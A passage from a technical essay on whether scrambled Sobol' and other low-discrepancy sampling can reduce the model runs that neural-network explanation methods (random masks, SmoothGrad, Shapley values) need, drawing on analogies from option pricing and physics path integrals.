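| Water flow through a borehole | 8 | 10,600 | 8 million | 2.1 |
| Electronic circuit | 6 | 2.1 million | 270 trillion | 4.0 |
| Piston cycle time | 7 | 11,800 | 88 million | 2.4 |
| Position of a robot arm | 8 | 3.4 | 585 | 1.8 |
| Weight of an aircraft wing | 10 | 280,000 | 2 trillion | 3.5 |

The smallest runs used 10,240 evaluations in all, slightly more than the 8,000 masks per image in *RISE*, so the 1,024-point column is the closest to what explanation methods can practically use. Variance fell faster than the n⁻³ rate in the theorem for smooth functions for two of the functions, and more slowly for the other three. The faster rates are possible because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the variance.

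The ratios are rough estimates. Under the scrambling Owen used, a few replicates can have unusually large errors, and a sample of ten will often miss them, making the variance look too small and the ratio too large. Even without such errors, the robot arm's ratio of 3.4 would have a 95% range of about 1 to 7. That uncertainty is negligible for a ratio of two million, but low-discrepancy sampling may have barely helped with the robot arm at the smallest size.

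The robot arm differs from the other functions in that the effect of one input depends heavily on the others. Its reach depends on sines and cosines of sums of joint angles, and each angle can take any value in a full circle. Owen remarks that people commonly explain RQMC's performance after the runs, by connecting the results to theorems, because one can't always tell from a formula whether main effects and low-order interactions dominate.

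## Whether explanation estimators meet the theorems' conditions

The variance shrinks at a rate near n⁻³ when the integrand's mixed derivatives have finite mean squares. An explanation's integrand includes both the model and the steps that turn uniform random numbers into a perturbed input, and either can make this condition fail.

### Kinks and jumps

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Its graph has a kink at z = 0. For example, the derivative of the two-input unit f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) with respect to x₁ jumps from 0 to 1 across the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Differentiating this jump with respect to x₂ gives a spike along the line that is infinitely tall and has an infinite mean square. The theorem for smooth functions therefore doesn't cover this unit or, in general, any ReLU network whose units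 combine two or more inputs.

Averaging f over x₂ with x₁ fixed gives x₁²/2, which has no kink. The unit's main effects are therefore smooth, and only its interaction has a kink. Low-discrepancy points help most with main effects, so kinks may do less damage than the theorem's condition suggests.

The weaker guarantees for scrambled points need only finite variance. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output has finite variance for inputs in a cube and for Gaussian noise. Owen adds that the variance of the estimate for a rough function may still appear to fall as some power of n, but that the power may be impossible to predict before the runs.

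SmoothGrad has a rougher integrand because it averages gradients. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece and jumps between pieces. Owen notes that for functions that take only the values 0 and 1, the variation V(f) is generally infinite unless the boundaries of the jumps run parallel to the axes. The boundaries between a ReLU network's linear pieces usually run at an angle. The problem remains with a smooth network, because the function Φ⁻¹ that produces the Gaussian noise becomes infinitely steep near 0 and 1. Even for a quadratic model, whose gradient is linear in the noise, the integrand's mean square slope is infinite. With a single noise coordinate, the variance under scrambling then falls roughly as n⁻² instead of n⁻³.

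### Smooth networks with random weights

Networks built from smooth functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, do have all their mixed derivatives, but these can be very large. Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber (2026), in *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube*, bounded them for fully connected networks with one output, L hidden layers of equal width, and inputs between 0 and 1. The weights are random Gaussian numbers with the variances of Xavier initialization, a common way to set a network's weights before training. With probability at least 1 − η, every mixed derivative in r different inputs is at most

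C₀ × r! × (C₁L)^(r−1) × (the product of β_j over these inputs)

everywhere in the cube. C₀ and C₁ are constants, and β_j is an upper limit on the overall size of the weights leading out of input j. For a single input, L drops out of the formula, so the first derivatives have a bound that does not depend on depth. Each further input multiplies the bound by L and by a growing factor from r!.

The bound holds only for very wide networks. With s inputs, the width must be at least a constant C times

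L³s²(1 + log s) + L²(1 + log(L/η)).

For 51 inputs and two hidden layers, the first term alone is about 100,000 units per layer, before multiplying by C.

Dick and colleagues then derive an integration error for randomly shifted lattice rules, another type of RQMC, whose points are multiples of one vector wrapped around the cube. Let b_j = C₁Lβ_j. Suppose that, however many inputs there are, each b_j stays below the j-th number in a fixed list whose p-th powers have a finite sum for some p below 1. The typical error then falls as n^(−r), with a constant that does not depend on s, where r is the smaller of 1/p − 1/2 and a number just under 1. If p is 2/3 or less, the rate is close to 1/n, and as p approaches 1 it drops to the 1/√n of MC. For example, b_j = 1/j² allows any p above 1/2, so the rate is close to 1/n.

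Ordinary Xavier weights do not satisfy this condition. They have the same distribution for every input, so in a wide network every β_j is about 1.4 and the sum grows with the number of inputs. Dick and colleagues conclude that a dimension-independent rate would need an initialization or a training penalty that shrinks the weights of later inputs. For an image, this would mean deciding in advance which pixels should barely affect the network's output.

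The bound also applies only before training, because its proof relies on each layer's random weights being independent of the earlier layers. Such a layer can stretch a small change in its input by a factor of about 2 in the worst direction, but by only about 1 in a typical direction. Because of the independence, the changes that reach a layer rarely point in its worst direction. Over ten layers, a factor of 2 per layer would multiply to about 1,000, while the 1.1 per layer that the proof allows at this depth multiplies to only 2.6. Training adjusts all layers together and can align them, which removes the independence. Dick and colleagues say that extending the result to trained networks would require limits on the weights during training, or a proof that training stays where the bounds hold.

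### On/off masks as experimental designs

On/off masks make the integrand discontinuous even if the network is smooth. If patch j of an image is visible when u_j is below 1/2, only the first binary digit of u_j matters: 0 means visible and 1 means hidden. (A patch that is visible a quarter of the time would use the first two digits.) The exact mean is an average over all 2^s masks, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the n sampled masks represent them.

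Let z_j be +1 when patch j is visible and −1 when it is hidden. Any function of the mask can be written as

f = μ + (a_j z_j for each patch) + (a_jk z_j z_k for each pair) + …

and so on up to the product of all s patches. These are the ANOVA terms, and the variance of each one is its coefficient squared.

The first binary digit of a Sobol' point's coordinate depends only on the point's index and the first row of that coordinate's generator matrix, a matrix of zeros and ones. The index runs from 0 to n − 1, where n = 2^m, and is written as m binary digits. The coordinate's first digit is 0 if the number of positions where both the row and the index contain a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd.

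The average of z_j z_k, the interaction of patches j and k, depends on the sum of the patches' first rows modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. If the sum contains a 1, z_j z_k is +1 at half of the points and −1 at the other half, so its average is exactly zero, which is the correct value. If the sum is all zeros, z_j z_k has the same value at every point, so the points do not average the interaction at all. The same rule holds for interactions among any number of patches.

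A small case has three patches and four masks, with first rows 10, 01 and 11.

| Index digits | Patch 1 (row 10) | Patch 2 (row 01) | Patch 3 (row 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | visible | visible | visible |
| 10 | hidden | visible | hidden |
| 01 | visible | hidden | hidden |
| 11 | hidden | hidden | visible |

Each patch is visible in two masks, and each pair of patches shows all four combinations once. But the three rows add up to 00, so the number of hidden patches is always even. If a model outputs 1 when all three patches are visible and 0 otherwise, its true average is 1/8, but these masks give 1/4. Scrambling flips each column with probability 1/2, which makes the estimate equally likely to be 1/4 or 0. The scrambled estimate is therefore unbiased, with a variance of 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.027 for an estimate from four independent masks.

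Statisticians call such a table a two-level experimental design, or orthogonal array. Its strength is the largest r for which every group of r columns contains all 2^r combinations equally often, so this table has strength 2. Owen also compares choosing sample points to designing an experiment, and notes that QMC constructions use algebra similar to that of classical designs.

For on/off masks, an interaction with coefficient a adds a²/n to the variance of the estimate under MC. Under scrambled Sobol' points it adds the full a² if the rows for its group of patches sum to zero, and nothing otherwise, so its gain (its variance relative to MC) is either n or 0. If the n masks are all different, one in every n groups has rows that sum to zero, counting the empty group. The total variance would therefore be about the same as under MC if the function's variance were spread evenly over all groups.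 Scrambled Sobol' points do better only when the zero sums fall on groups that contribute little to the function's variance, which are usually the large ones. As n grows, the error from a given group stays at its full size until the group's rows have a nonzero sum, and then disappears, so the variance does not fall as a general power of n.

### How many masks 196 patches need

A 224×224 image cut into 16×16 patches has 196 of them. To balance all pairs, the 196 first rows must all be different, and none may be all zeros. Eight binary digits give 255 such rows, so 2⁸ = 256 runs are enough. A program can number the patches from 1 to 196 and use each number in binary as that patch's first row.

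Balancing triples as well requires that no row be the sum of two others. Putting an extra 1 in front of every row ensures this, because the sum of any two rows then starts with 0 and cannot equal a third. Each row now has nine digits, which means 512 runs. The extra digit also arranges the masks in complementary pairs, since changing the first digit of the index flips every patch.

Groups of four require many more runs. Four rows sum to zero whenever two pairs of rows have the same sum. The sums of all 19,110 pairs of patches must therefore differ from one another, from the 196 rows themselves, and from zero, which requires 19,307 different strings of digits. Fourteen digits give only 16,384, so a linear design (one that uses rows in this way) needs at least fifteen digits, or 32,768 runs. Rao proved in 1947 that every two-level design of strength 4 with 196 columns, linear or not, needs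 at least 19,307 runs.

Error-correcting codes must meet the same condition. A code can correct any two wrong digits only if every set of one or two errors produces a different pattern of failed parity checks, just as the single rows and pair sums must all differ here. BCH codes, a standard family, provide suitable rows of sixteen digits for up to 255 patches, so 2^16 (65,536) runs are enough. The table below applies the same reasoning to the 49 grid cells of the random-mask recipe.

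| Groups balanced exactly | Runs for 49 cells | Runs for 196 patches |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 64 | 256 |
| All triples | 128 | 512 |
| All fourfold groups | at least 2,048; 4,096 suffice | at least 32,768; 65,536 suffice |

These figures are for linear designs. Nonlinear designs can be slightly smaller, and known ones balance all pairs of 196 patches in 200 runs and all triples in 400. With 49 cells, even fourfold balance is practical, since it takes 4,096 masks, close to the 4,000 that Petsiuk and colleagues used for VGG16. But this balance applies only to the grid before the program enlarges and shifts it. The program uses more than the first digit of the two shift coordinates, so the argument for single digits does not cover them.

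### Estimating a patch's effect

To estimate the effect of one patch, a design must balance groups one patch larger than the model's largest interactions, which is one patch more than estimating the mean requires. If we ignore the enlargement and shift, the random-mask score of cell p is μ + a_p, the mean plus the cell's own coefficient. The estimate of a_p is the average of f × z_p. Multiplying by z_p turns a pair interaction z_j z_k into the triple product z_p z_j z_k, which averages to zero only if the design balances that triple.

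If a model of 196 patches has no interactions larger than pairs, 256 runs can give its exact mean, but a linear design needs 512 runs to give an exact score for every patch. With triple interactions, the mean takes 512 runs and the scores take at least 32,768.

With 512 runs, triple interactions can cause more error than they do under MC. The 195 patches other than p form about 1.2 million triples. If we choose the rows at random from the 256 that start with 1, the rows of about 4,800 of these triples add up to the row of patch p, and the coefficients of those triples enter p's score at full size. If the variance from triples is evenly spread, about 1/253 of it enters the score's error, compared with 1/512 under independent masks. The design removes all the error from single patches and pairs but roughly doubles the error from triples, so whether it helps depends on how the network's variance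 divides between pairs and triples.

### Patches that share a row

People usually take Sobol' points from a software library instead of choosing the rows themselves. The first row of every Sobol' generator matrix starts with 1, so the second unscrambled point is 1/2 in every coordinate. On/off masks from Sobol' points therefore come in complementary pairs, and all groups with an odd number of patches are balanced. But the rows of different patches are not guaranteed to differ at small n.

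If two patches have the same first row, every mask hides both or neither. Both common kinds of scrambling flip the first digit of a coordinate for all n points in a replicate or for none, so after scrambling the two patches are either still always masked together, or one is visible exactly when the other is hidden. The estimated effect of patch j is then a_j + a_k or a_j − a_k, where k is the other patch, and more model runs within the replicate cannot separate the two effects.

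With 196 patches and 256 Sobol' points, some patches must share a row, because each row has seven free digits and only 128 different rows are possible. At least 68 patches must repeat another patch's row. With 1,024 points there are 512 possible rows. If the free digits were independent random bits, about 37 of the 19,110 pairs of patches would share a row, and about 9 would with 4,096 points. The true number depends on the library's constants, and may be smaller because Joe and Kuo chose theirs for balance in small groups of coordinates. A program can count the shared rows without running the model.

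Averaging several replicates reduces the problem slowly. Each replicate draws new random flips, so an irrelevant patch that shares its row with a patch of effect a gets a false effect of either +a or −a each time. Averaging ten replicates of 1,024 masks leaves a typical error of 0.32a from this source, whereas 10,240 independent masks would leave 0.01a. The spread between replicates reveals the error, and assigning the patches different rows directly, as in the designs above, avoids the error.

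The general theorems can also require more points than on/off masks need. The masks of two patches are balanced as soon as the two first rows differ. For coordinates 38 and 39, this may happen well before the 65,536 points at which the theorems guarantee balance.

### Orderings

Sorting uniform numbers into an ordering makes the integrand jump along diagonals rather than lines parallel to an axis, because features i and j change places where u_i = u_j. The balanced boxes of a digital net have sides parallel to the axes, so they don't fit the regions where the integrand is constant. Mitchell and colleagues state that the results for the unit cube do not extend to orderings.

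The case of two interacting features, i and j, shows how much of the advantage remains. The integrand for i contains a function that is 1 when u_j < u_i and 0 otherwise. If 1,024 scrambled points have the best possible balance in these two coordinates (t = 0), the square can be divided into 32×32 small squares with one point in each. The function is constant on every small square off the diagonal, so only the 32 diagonal squares, which make up 1/32 of the area, cause error. The largest gain for such points in two dimensions is 2, so the variance is at most 2/32, or one sixteenth, of the MC variance.

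For general n, the improvement over MC is at least a factor of about √n/2, so the variance falls at least as fast as n^(−3/2). This rate is faster than MC's 1/n but much slower than n⁻³. The function's main effects are straight lines in u_i and u_j and cause little error, so the slower rate comes from its interaction.

With more features, the boundaries cut a larger share of the small cubes. In r coordinates, n small cubes have sides of length n^(−1/r), and the share that a diagonal cuts is roughly proportional to this length. In ten coordinates, 1,024 small cubes have sides of 1/2. Each small cube is cut by at least one diagonal, because at least two of the ten coordinates must lie in the same half. This argument therefore guarantees no improvement for an interaction that involves all ten features.

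Mitchell and colleagues convert Sobol' points to orderings in a different way. They turn d − 2 uniform numbers into angles that specify a point on a sphere, map the point into d dimensions, and sort its d coordinates. They prove that uniform points on the sphere make every ordering equally likely. However, they note that the known discrepancy rates for the cube do not carry over to the sphere or to orderings. The boundary where two features swap places can also depend on many of the angles, whereas if the uniform numbers are sorted directly, it depends on only two of them.

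Writing a Shapley value as an integral over q separates the smooth part of the problem from the discrete part. At a given q, the probability of a coalition is a product of factors q and 1 − q. The average change e_i(q) is therefore a polynomial in q, and evaluating it at a few well-chosen values of q gives an accurate integral. But each value of e_i(q) is an average over on/off coalitions, and most of the model runs go into estimating these averages.

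Drawing coalitions directly, as KernelSHAP does, combines both kinds of jump. One uniform number selects the coalition's size, and the integrand jumps at fixed thresholds of that number, along boundaries parallel to the axes. Scrambled Sobol' points put exactly one value of that number in each of n equal intervals, so every size occurs within two draws of its expected count. If the program then picks the members by sorting the remaining d numbers, the integrand also jumps across diagonal boundaries.

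### Random orderings combined with continuous inputs

The same difficulty arises when only part of the randomness is discrete. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) uses Shapley's rule to divide the variance of a function's output among its d independent inputs. The shares, called Shapley effects, measure how much each input matters across all possible input values rather than for one prediction. Each sample consists of two random input vectors, x and y, and a random ordering of the inputs. The algorithm evaluates the function at x, then replaces the entries of x with those of y one at a time in that order, re-evaluating the function after each replacement. This takes d + 1 evaluations and yields one estimate of every input's share.

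Low-discrepancy points can supply x and y, but Goda wrote that improving the convergence "seems quite hard". The ordering is discrete, and the integrand in x and y changes with it, so the standard theory for smooth integrands does not apply. Two older measures of importance avoid this problem because they compare fixed sets of inputs and need no random ordering. One is the variance of an input's main effect, and the other is its total effect, which also includes all its interactions.

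If x and y come from low-discrepancy points but the orderings are still drawn independently at random, the gain is limited. The samples' variance splits into a part that depends on x and y alone and a part that also involves the ordering. Low-discrepancy points can reduce only the first part faster than 1/n. If the ordering is involved in a quarter of the variance, they can cut the number of runs by at most a factor of four, however smooth the function is. Owen similarly expects point sets that take some coordinates from Monte Carlo to converge at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate, probably with a smaller constant. The same limit applies to explanation methods that mask an input with low-discrepancy points but fill in the hidden features with independent random draws from other data.

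## Why the method worked in finance and physics

Three years after Bratley, Fox and Niederreiter stopped at 12 inputs, Paskov and Traub (1995), in *Faster Valuation of Financial Derivatives*, used Sobol' points on integrals with up to 360 inputs. They priced a collateralized mortgage obligation, a security that pools home loans and divides the repayments among classes of investors, called tranches. Interest rates change at random every month, so thirty years gives 360 inputs. A tranche's price is the average value of its payments over all possible interest-rate histories.

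Even with rather few points, Sobol' points beat Halton points, plain MC, and MC with antithetic variables, which pairs each random point with its mirror image, on this security. A follow-up, *New Results on Deterministic Pricing of Financial Derivatives*, tested a generalized version of Faure's points. On the hardest tranche, 170 of these points reached an accuracy for which MC needed 2,700, about 16 times as many. With 360 inputs, Faure's points need a base of at least 360, so 170 points are too few to put one in each interval of even the coarsest set that the construction balances. The theorems about digital nets therefore do not explain the result.

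In *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen (1997) attributed such successes to low effective dimension. They studied integrands similar to Paskov and Traub's, which were proprietary. As Owen recounts, main effects made up about 99.96% of the variance in one of these and about 94.1% in a harder one. Sobol' points average main effects almost exactly. Even if they did no better than Monte Carlo on everything else, they would reduce the variance by a factor of 2,500 in the first case and 17 in the second.

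A price that changes by a small random percentage each month shows how hundreds of inputs can act almost separately. The final price is the starting price times 360 random factors, and a product can be the worst case for low-discrepancy points. But these factors are all close to 1, and in (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab the last term is tiny when a and b are small. Suppose the logarithm of the final price has variance v, spread evenly over many Gaussian inputs. Main effects then account for a share of about

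v / (e^v − 1)

of the price's variance. This is 98% if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 58% if it has a standard deviation of 1. The number of months hardly matters. What counts is how far the whole product moves.

### Putting most of a path into the first inputs

Models of prices and interest rates usually start from Brownian motion, a running total of independent Gaussian steps. Take two steps of variance 1, and let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussian inputs. The obvious recipe adds one step at a time:

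W₁ = z₁, W₂ = z₁ + z₂.

A Brownian bridge draws the end point first and then fills in the middle:

W₂ = √2 × z₁, W₁ = W₂/2 + z₂/√2.

In both recipes W₁ has variance 1, W₂ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Together with the zero means, these numbers determine a Gaussian distribution, so both recipes produce the same distribution of paths. But z₁ accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance in the first recipe and 2.5 in the second.

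With more steps, the bridge keeps halving the gaps. Between known values at times a and b, the value at time t is the linear interpolation plus independent Gaussian noise with variance (t − a)(b − t)/(b − a). This variance shrinks as the gaps do, so later inputs add only fine detail.

Principal components concentrate even more of the path's variance in the first inputs. This construction takes the eigenvectors of the whole path's covariance matrix C and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first input controls the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second input controls the one with the next largest, and so on. Scoleri, Bianchetti and Kucherenko (2017), in *Application of Quasi Monte Carlo and Global Sensitivity Analysis to Option Pricing*, note that no other construction captures more of the path's variance with the same number of inputs. For a path of 256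 equal steps, the shares of variance are as follows.

| Inputs used | Step by step | Brownian bridge | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 0.8% | 67% | 81% |
| First 2 | 1.6% | 83% | 90% |
| First 4 | 3.1% | 92% | 95% |
| First 8 | 6.1% | 96% | 97% |

All three recipes multiply the vector of inputs by a matrix A with AAᵀ = C, and any such matrix gives the same distribution of paths. The payoff's mean and variance therefore stay the same, and so does the MC error, σ/√n. But the error of low-discrepancy points can change a great deal, because the choice of A determines how each input affects the path, and the ANOVA terms depend on this.

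When the 256-step path is built step by step, its end point W is a sum of 256 equally important inputs, and main effects account for only about 73% of the variance of the payoff max(W, 0). With the bridge, W is a multiple of z₁ alone, so a single main effect accounts for all of the variance. The bridge also gives the most important inputs the earliest Sobol' coordinates, which have the best joint balance.

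In *The importance of being scrambled*, Hok and Kucherenko (2023) estimated the price of an Asian option, which pays the amount by which an asset's average price over a year exceeds a fixed strike price. They also estimated the option's delta, the derivative of its price with respect to the asset's starting price. Each simulated path had 256 steps and started at a price of 100. They compared 40,960 MC paths with the same number of paths built through a Brownian bridge from ten replicates of 4,096 scrambled Sobol' points. Squaring the ratio of MC error to Sobol' error gives the factor by which the Sobol' points reduce the number of paths needed for a given accuracy.

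| Strike price | Error ratio, price | Saving in runs, price | Error ratio, delta | Saving in runs, delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 89 | about 7,900 | 10 | about 100 |
| 100 | 36 | about 1,300 | 4 | about 16 |
| 120 | 3 | about 9 | 3 | about 9 |

Ten replicates give only rough ratios, but the differences are large. At a strike of 120, most paths pay nothing, and the price depends on the few that do. The delta is the nearest counterpart in finance to the averaged gradients of SmoothGrad. Differentiating the payoff turns its kink into a jump, and most of the saving disappears at the two lower strikes. The fitted rates for the RQMC error were n^-0.70 to n^-0.79 for prices, but only n^-0.62 to n^-0.66 for deltas.

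A bridge can also make things worse. Scoleri and colleagues found that the bridge and principal components lowered the effective dimension in most of their cases but not in all, and they cite earlier work in which the bridge did worse than the step-by-step recipe. A contract that pays the gain in each period and ignores the losses shows how this happens. With two periods, it pays max(z₁, 0) + max(z₂, 0) under the step-by-step recipe, which is exactly additive. Under the bridge, the two steps become (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and the same payoff equals

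(z₁ + max(|z₁|, |z₂|)) / √2.

The maximum depends on both inputs jointly, so the bridge has created an interaction between them. The right construction therefore depends on the payoff as well as the path.

### Oscillators, groundwater and Keister's integral

Physicists can compute a quantum particle's average properties by averaging over all the paths it might take. In *Quasi-Monte Carlo methods for lattice systems*, Jansen, Leovey and colleagues (2018) cut time into slices, so a path becomes a list of positions with one input per slice. They began with a harmonic oscillator, a particle on an ideal spring. With 51 slices, the error of scrambled Sobol' points fell as 1/n, while the error of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual method in physics, fell as 1/√n. The random-mask recipe also happens to have 51 inputs.

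The harmonic oscillator is an easy case. Its paths are Gaussian, so the average squared position is a polynomial of degree two in the inputs. Such a polynomial cannot contain interactions among three or more inputs, so the effective dimension in the superposition sense is at most 2, however many slices there are. Using principal components also reduces the number of important inputs.

Adding a fourth-power term to the spring's energy makes the paths non-Gaussian. Jansen and colleagues still drew Gaussian paths but weighted each one to correct for the difference. The error in the average squared position fell as about n^-0.76 with both 100 and 1,000 slices. At this rate, halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many points, compared with four times as many for MC.

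The total time span T that the path covered had a much stronger effect than the number of slices.

| Time span T | Effective dimension, truncation sense | Error falls roughly as |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | about 4 | n^-1 |
| 1.5 | about 20 | n^-0.75 |
| Above 5 | not given | n^-0.5 |

At T = 5, the relative error was still about 15% after 524,288 samples. Jansen and colleagues suspected that the weights fluctuated too much because the Gaussian paths overlapped too little with the paths that mattered.

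In problems with random materials, the inputs have a built-in order of importance. To predict how water flows through ground of uncertain permeability, for example, modelers can describe the permeability as a sum of fixed spatial patterns with random coefficients. Each coefficient is an input, and later patterns generally matter less. Kuo, Schwab and Sloan (2012), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo methods for high-dimensional integration*, show how to construct lattice rules for weights suited to such problems. The error falls at almost 1/n in any number of dimensions, a rate that is proved for a weighted class of functions rather than measured. The weight for each group of inputs is a factor that depends on the group's size, multiplied by a factor for each input in the group. Dick and colleagues' derivative bound for random tanh networks has the same form, but its factors don't shrink for later inputs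 when the network has ordinary Xavier weights.

Keister's integral, a benchmark from 1996, is the average of cos(‖x‖) over Gaussian points x in d dimensions, up to a constant factor. Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin, and each coordinate has variance 1/2. The function is isotropic, meaning that it depends only on this distance, so every input is equally important and rotating the inputs changes nothing. Its effective dimension in the truncation sense is therefore close to d.

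Its interactions are nevertheless of low order. The squared distance is a sum of d separate terms, and the distance has a standard deviation of only about 1/2 for any large d. A parabola approximates the cosine well over such a short range. Expanding the function in powers of the squared distance's deviation from its mean shows that main effects and pairwise interactions account for about 99% of the variance when d is large. This case is more encouraging for image explanations than the mortgage example is, because it doesn't require a few inputs to dominate.

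### Payoffs with jumps

Many contracts have payoffs that jump between zero and a positive amount. A digital option pays a fixed sum only if a price ends above a threshold, and a barrier option becomes worthless if the price ever crosses a set level. These jumps usually run at an angle to the axes, and jumps of that kind make low-discrepancy sampling less accurate.

Low dimension alone does not guarantee a fast convergence rate, as a digital payoff with two Gaussian inputs shows. Let the payoff be 1 if z₁ + z₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1/2, so MC with 1,024 runs has a typical error of 0.0156. In the unit square, where z₁ = Φ⁻¹(u₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(u₂), the payoff jumps along the diagonal u₁ + u₂ = 1. As with Shapley orderings, scrambled points with the best possible balance are only guaranteed to cut the variance by a factor of 16, so the typical error is at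 most 0.0039.

One repair is to rotate the inputs so that the first one controls (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The jump is then parallel to an axis, and balanced points handle it well. Pre-integration goes further by averaging out one input exactly. Averaging over z₁ with z₂ held fixed turns the payoff into the probability that z₁ exceeds −z₂, which is Φ(z₂). Since Φ(z₂) equals u₂, the jump has become a straight line. With 1,024 runs, MC on this line has a typical error of 0.009, while scrambled points have an error of about 0.000009. Pre-integration can help even when it only reduces 100 dimensions to 99, which Owen remarks may seem surprising, because the remaining function can be much smoother.

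Pre-integration requires an average over the chosen input that has a closed form or at least takes little computation. *An integrated quasi-Monte Carlo method for handling high dimensional problems with discontinuities* (He and Wang, 2019) avoids this requirement by using only the location of the jump. Suppose that, for given values of the other inputs, the payoff is nonzero only when u₁ lies between Γ₁ and Γ₂. The method draws u₁ from that interval alone and multiplies the payoff by the interval's length, Γ₂ − Γ₁. The new function has the same mean as the old one and no more variance, and it is continuous if the thresholds and the rest of the payoff are. For common options, the thresholds follow from a formula for the payoff.

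The benefit of smoothing depends on what roughness remains. Case (2025), in *Confidence intervals for empirical convergence rates of randomised quasi-Monte Carlo*, averaged out the leading principal component in Asian and barrier contracts with 121 dates. For the digital Asian option, this made the error fall faster by about half a power of n, so every hundredfold increase in n cut the error by an extra factor of ten. For the barrier option, the error became six to nine times smaller, but the rate barely changed. This is probably because the barrier option's threshold is the most extreme of 121 thresholds, one for each date, and switching between them leaves kinks even after averaging removes the jump.

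Both repairs generally require extra model runs at every sample point when applied to a neural network, either to find where the output jumps or bends or to average it along a direction. If each average needs 16 runs, a total of 4,096 runs leaves only 256 points for sampling the other inputs. Smoothing would then have to reduce the error enough to make up for using one-sixteenth as many points.

### The argument by analogy

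Low-discrepancy points worked well on finance integrals with 360 inputs, even though theory made such integrals look hopeless. Explanation estimators also average over tens, hundreds or thousands of inputs. We can expect the same points to reduce the computation these estimators need only if the estimators share the features that made the finance integrals easy.

One reason the method worked in finance is that the structure of the problem is known. An analyst who prices an option has specified the random process and has a formula for the payoff. The analyst can see from the formula where the payoff jumps and often which way of constructing the path suits it. An explanation method also has full control over its random masks or noise, but although the network's weights are available, nobody can read off from millions of them which patches interact.

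The inputs in finance and physics also had a natural ordering. Nearby points on a Brownian path are strongly correlated, so a few principal components can describe most of the path. SmoothGrad instead adds independent noise of equal variance to every pixel. The covariance matrix of that noise has equal eigenvalues, so no small set of components captures most of the variance, and there is no reason to prefer one rotation over another before running the model. The choice of rotation can still matter once the model runs. For options on several assets, Case found that choosing different directions among equal eigenvalues changed the measured convergence rate, and that the better choice depended on the payoff.

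Researchers can order the inputs by measuring gradients. Jansen and colleagues use a bound on the variance of all ANOVA terms involving an input. With slopes taken in the unit cube, this variance is at most the input's mean squared slope divided by π². One backward pass gives the slopes for every input. This works best for smooth functions of continuous inputs. For SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise, the mean squared slope in the unit cube is typically infinite, so the bound doesn't help, but slopes with respect to the noise itself can still rank the pixels. The method doesn't apply to on/off masks because they have no slopes.

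Masks have an exact counterpart to the Brownian bridge. The first input could set how many of the 196 patches are visible, the second how many of these lie in the left half of the image, and so on down to single patches. With the right conditional probabilities, the masks keep their original distribution. This construction would help if the model's output depended mainly on how much of each region is visible. If the output depended on a few particular patches, the construction could create interactions between the inputs, much as the bridge does for a contract that pays each period's gains.

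Option payoffs in finance have kinks and jumps, but analysts usually know where they are and can rotate them, average them out or sample around them. Some networks use only smooth functions, which is easy to check. For ReLU networks and on/off masks, the integrand is rough by construction, so we still need to measure how much of the roughness lies in main effects, where it does little harm.

Of the method's premises, low interaction order is the one that finance gives other fields the least reason to assume. A product of 360 factors can be nearly additive because price movements are small, but other functions of 360 inputs need not be. Masking half an image is not a small change, so the same explanation does not apply there. Even in finance, researchers found the evidence for low interaction order by estimating the ANOVA variances of particular integrands, after low-discrepancy points had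 already worked. Owen says that the usual way to find out whether an integrand is suitable is to run a few RQMC replicates and see how small their variance is.

An explanation estimator can benefit even if its function is less than 99.96% additive. Owen notes that for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate, even a fivefold reduction in variance may be very welcome. If the low-discrepancy points average some ANOVA terms exactly and do no better than Monte Carlo on the rest, a fivefold reduction requires the exactly averaged terms to hold 80% of the variance.

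Low-discrepancy sampling's advantage at one setting of a method may not hold at others. For the anharmonic oscillator, the advantage over Monte Carlo disappeared as T grew from 0.2 to 5, even though the energy formula stayed the same. The noise level in SmoothGrad could have a similar effect, since a network that is nearly linear over small perturbations may have strong interactions between its inputs over large ones.

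## How strongly trained networks combine their inputs

Several groups since 2020 have estimated the interaction order of trained networks, much as researchers did earlier for option prices. Most of the work on image classifiers reports the mean dimension, which is the average interaction order weighted by variance.

### Changing one input at a time

For a function f of d independent inputs with variance σ², the mean dimension is

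ν = (τ₁² + τ₂² + … + τ_d²) / σ²,

where τ_j² is, as before, half the mean squared change in f from redrawing input j alone. An interaction among three inputs changes when we redraw any of the three, so its variance counts three times.

With d inputs and N redraws per input, using a separate pair of model runs for each comparison takes 2Nd runs. A radial scheme changes each input separately from a shared baseline, which takes N(d + 1) runs. The "winding stairs" scheme takes about the same number, but it keeps each change before making the next, so each run is the baseline for the one after it. Hoyt and Owen found that sharing runs can make estimates less accurate, because one extreme baseline value distorts all d comparisons. For a product of many standard Gaussian inputs, the radial scheme has about 2d/3 times the variance of separate pairs, which far outweighs the benefit of halving the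 number of runs. On their digit classifier, winding stairs had a lower variance than the radial scheme in every comparison.

They used a million redraws for each of 784 pixels, or nearly 800 million runs for one distribution of pixels. A rough estimate needs far fewer, but even 100 redraws for each of 196 image patches take 19,700 runs, about five times the 4,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used to explain one VGG16 prediction. So it makes sense to measure the mean dimension on a few representative inputs rather than before every explanation.

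### A digit classifier before and after softmax

Hoyt and Owen's classifier was a small convolutional network that recognized handwritten digits in 28×28 greyscale images with 98.5% accuracy. It computed ten scores called logits, one per digit. A final step called softmax converted the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The table gives the range of estimated mean dimensions over the ten digits.

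| Source of each pixel's value | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white at random | 1.66 to 1.79 | 8.67 to 18.69, but 936 for digit 1 |
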